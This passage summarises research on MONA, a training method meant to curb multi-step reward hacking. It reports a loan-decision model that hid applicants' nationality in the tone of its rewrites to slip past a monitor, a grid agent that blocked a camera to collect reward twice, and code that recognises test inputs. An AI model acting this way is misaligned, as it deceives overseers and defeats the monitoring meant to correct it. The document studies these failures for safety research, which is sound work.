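In the loan task, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicts the correct answer, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were better than they could have been without information about nationality. When the nationalities were swapped, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and swapping nationalities did not change its performance.

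The third environment is a grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but some horizons long enough for the task were still too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. An intermediate horizon is best here for a different reason than in the studies of overfitting, because a longer one would let the agent collect more reward through unintended behavior.

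The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its result served as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. An agent trained on immediate rewards and approval will also generally collect less measured reward than one trained on the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it. In early 2025 the researchers therefore considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time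 and recommended better monitoring first.

The experiments do not measure this loss of performance where it would be greatest. In the programming and loan tasks, the extra reward from ordinary training came from behavior the designer did not want, so giving it up sacrificed no useful performance. A task where the reward matches what the designer wants, but no overseer can foresee the best strategy, would show how much useful performance the short horizon gives up.
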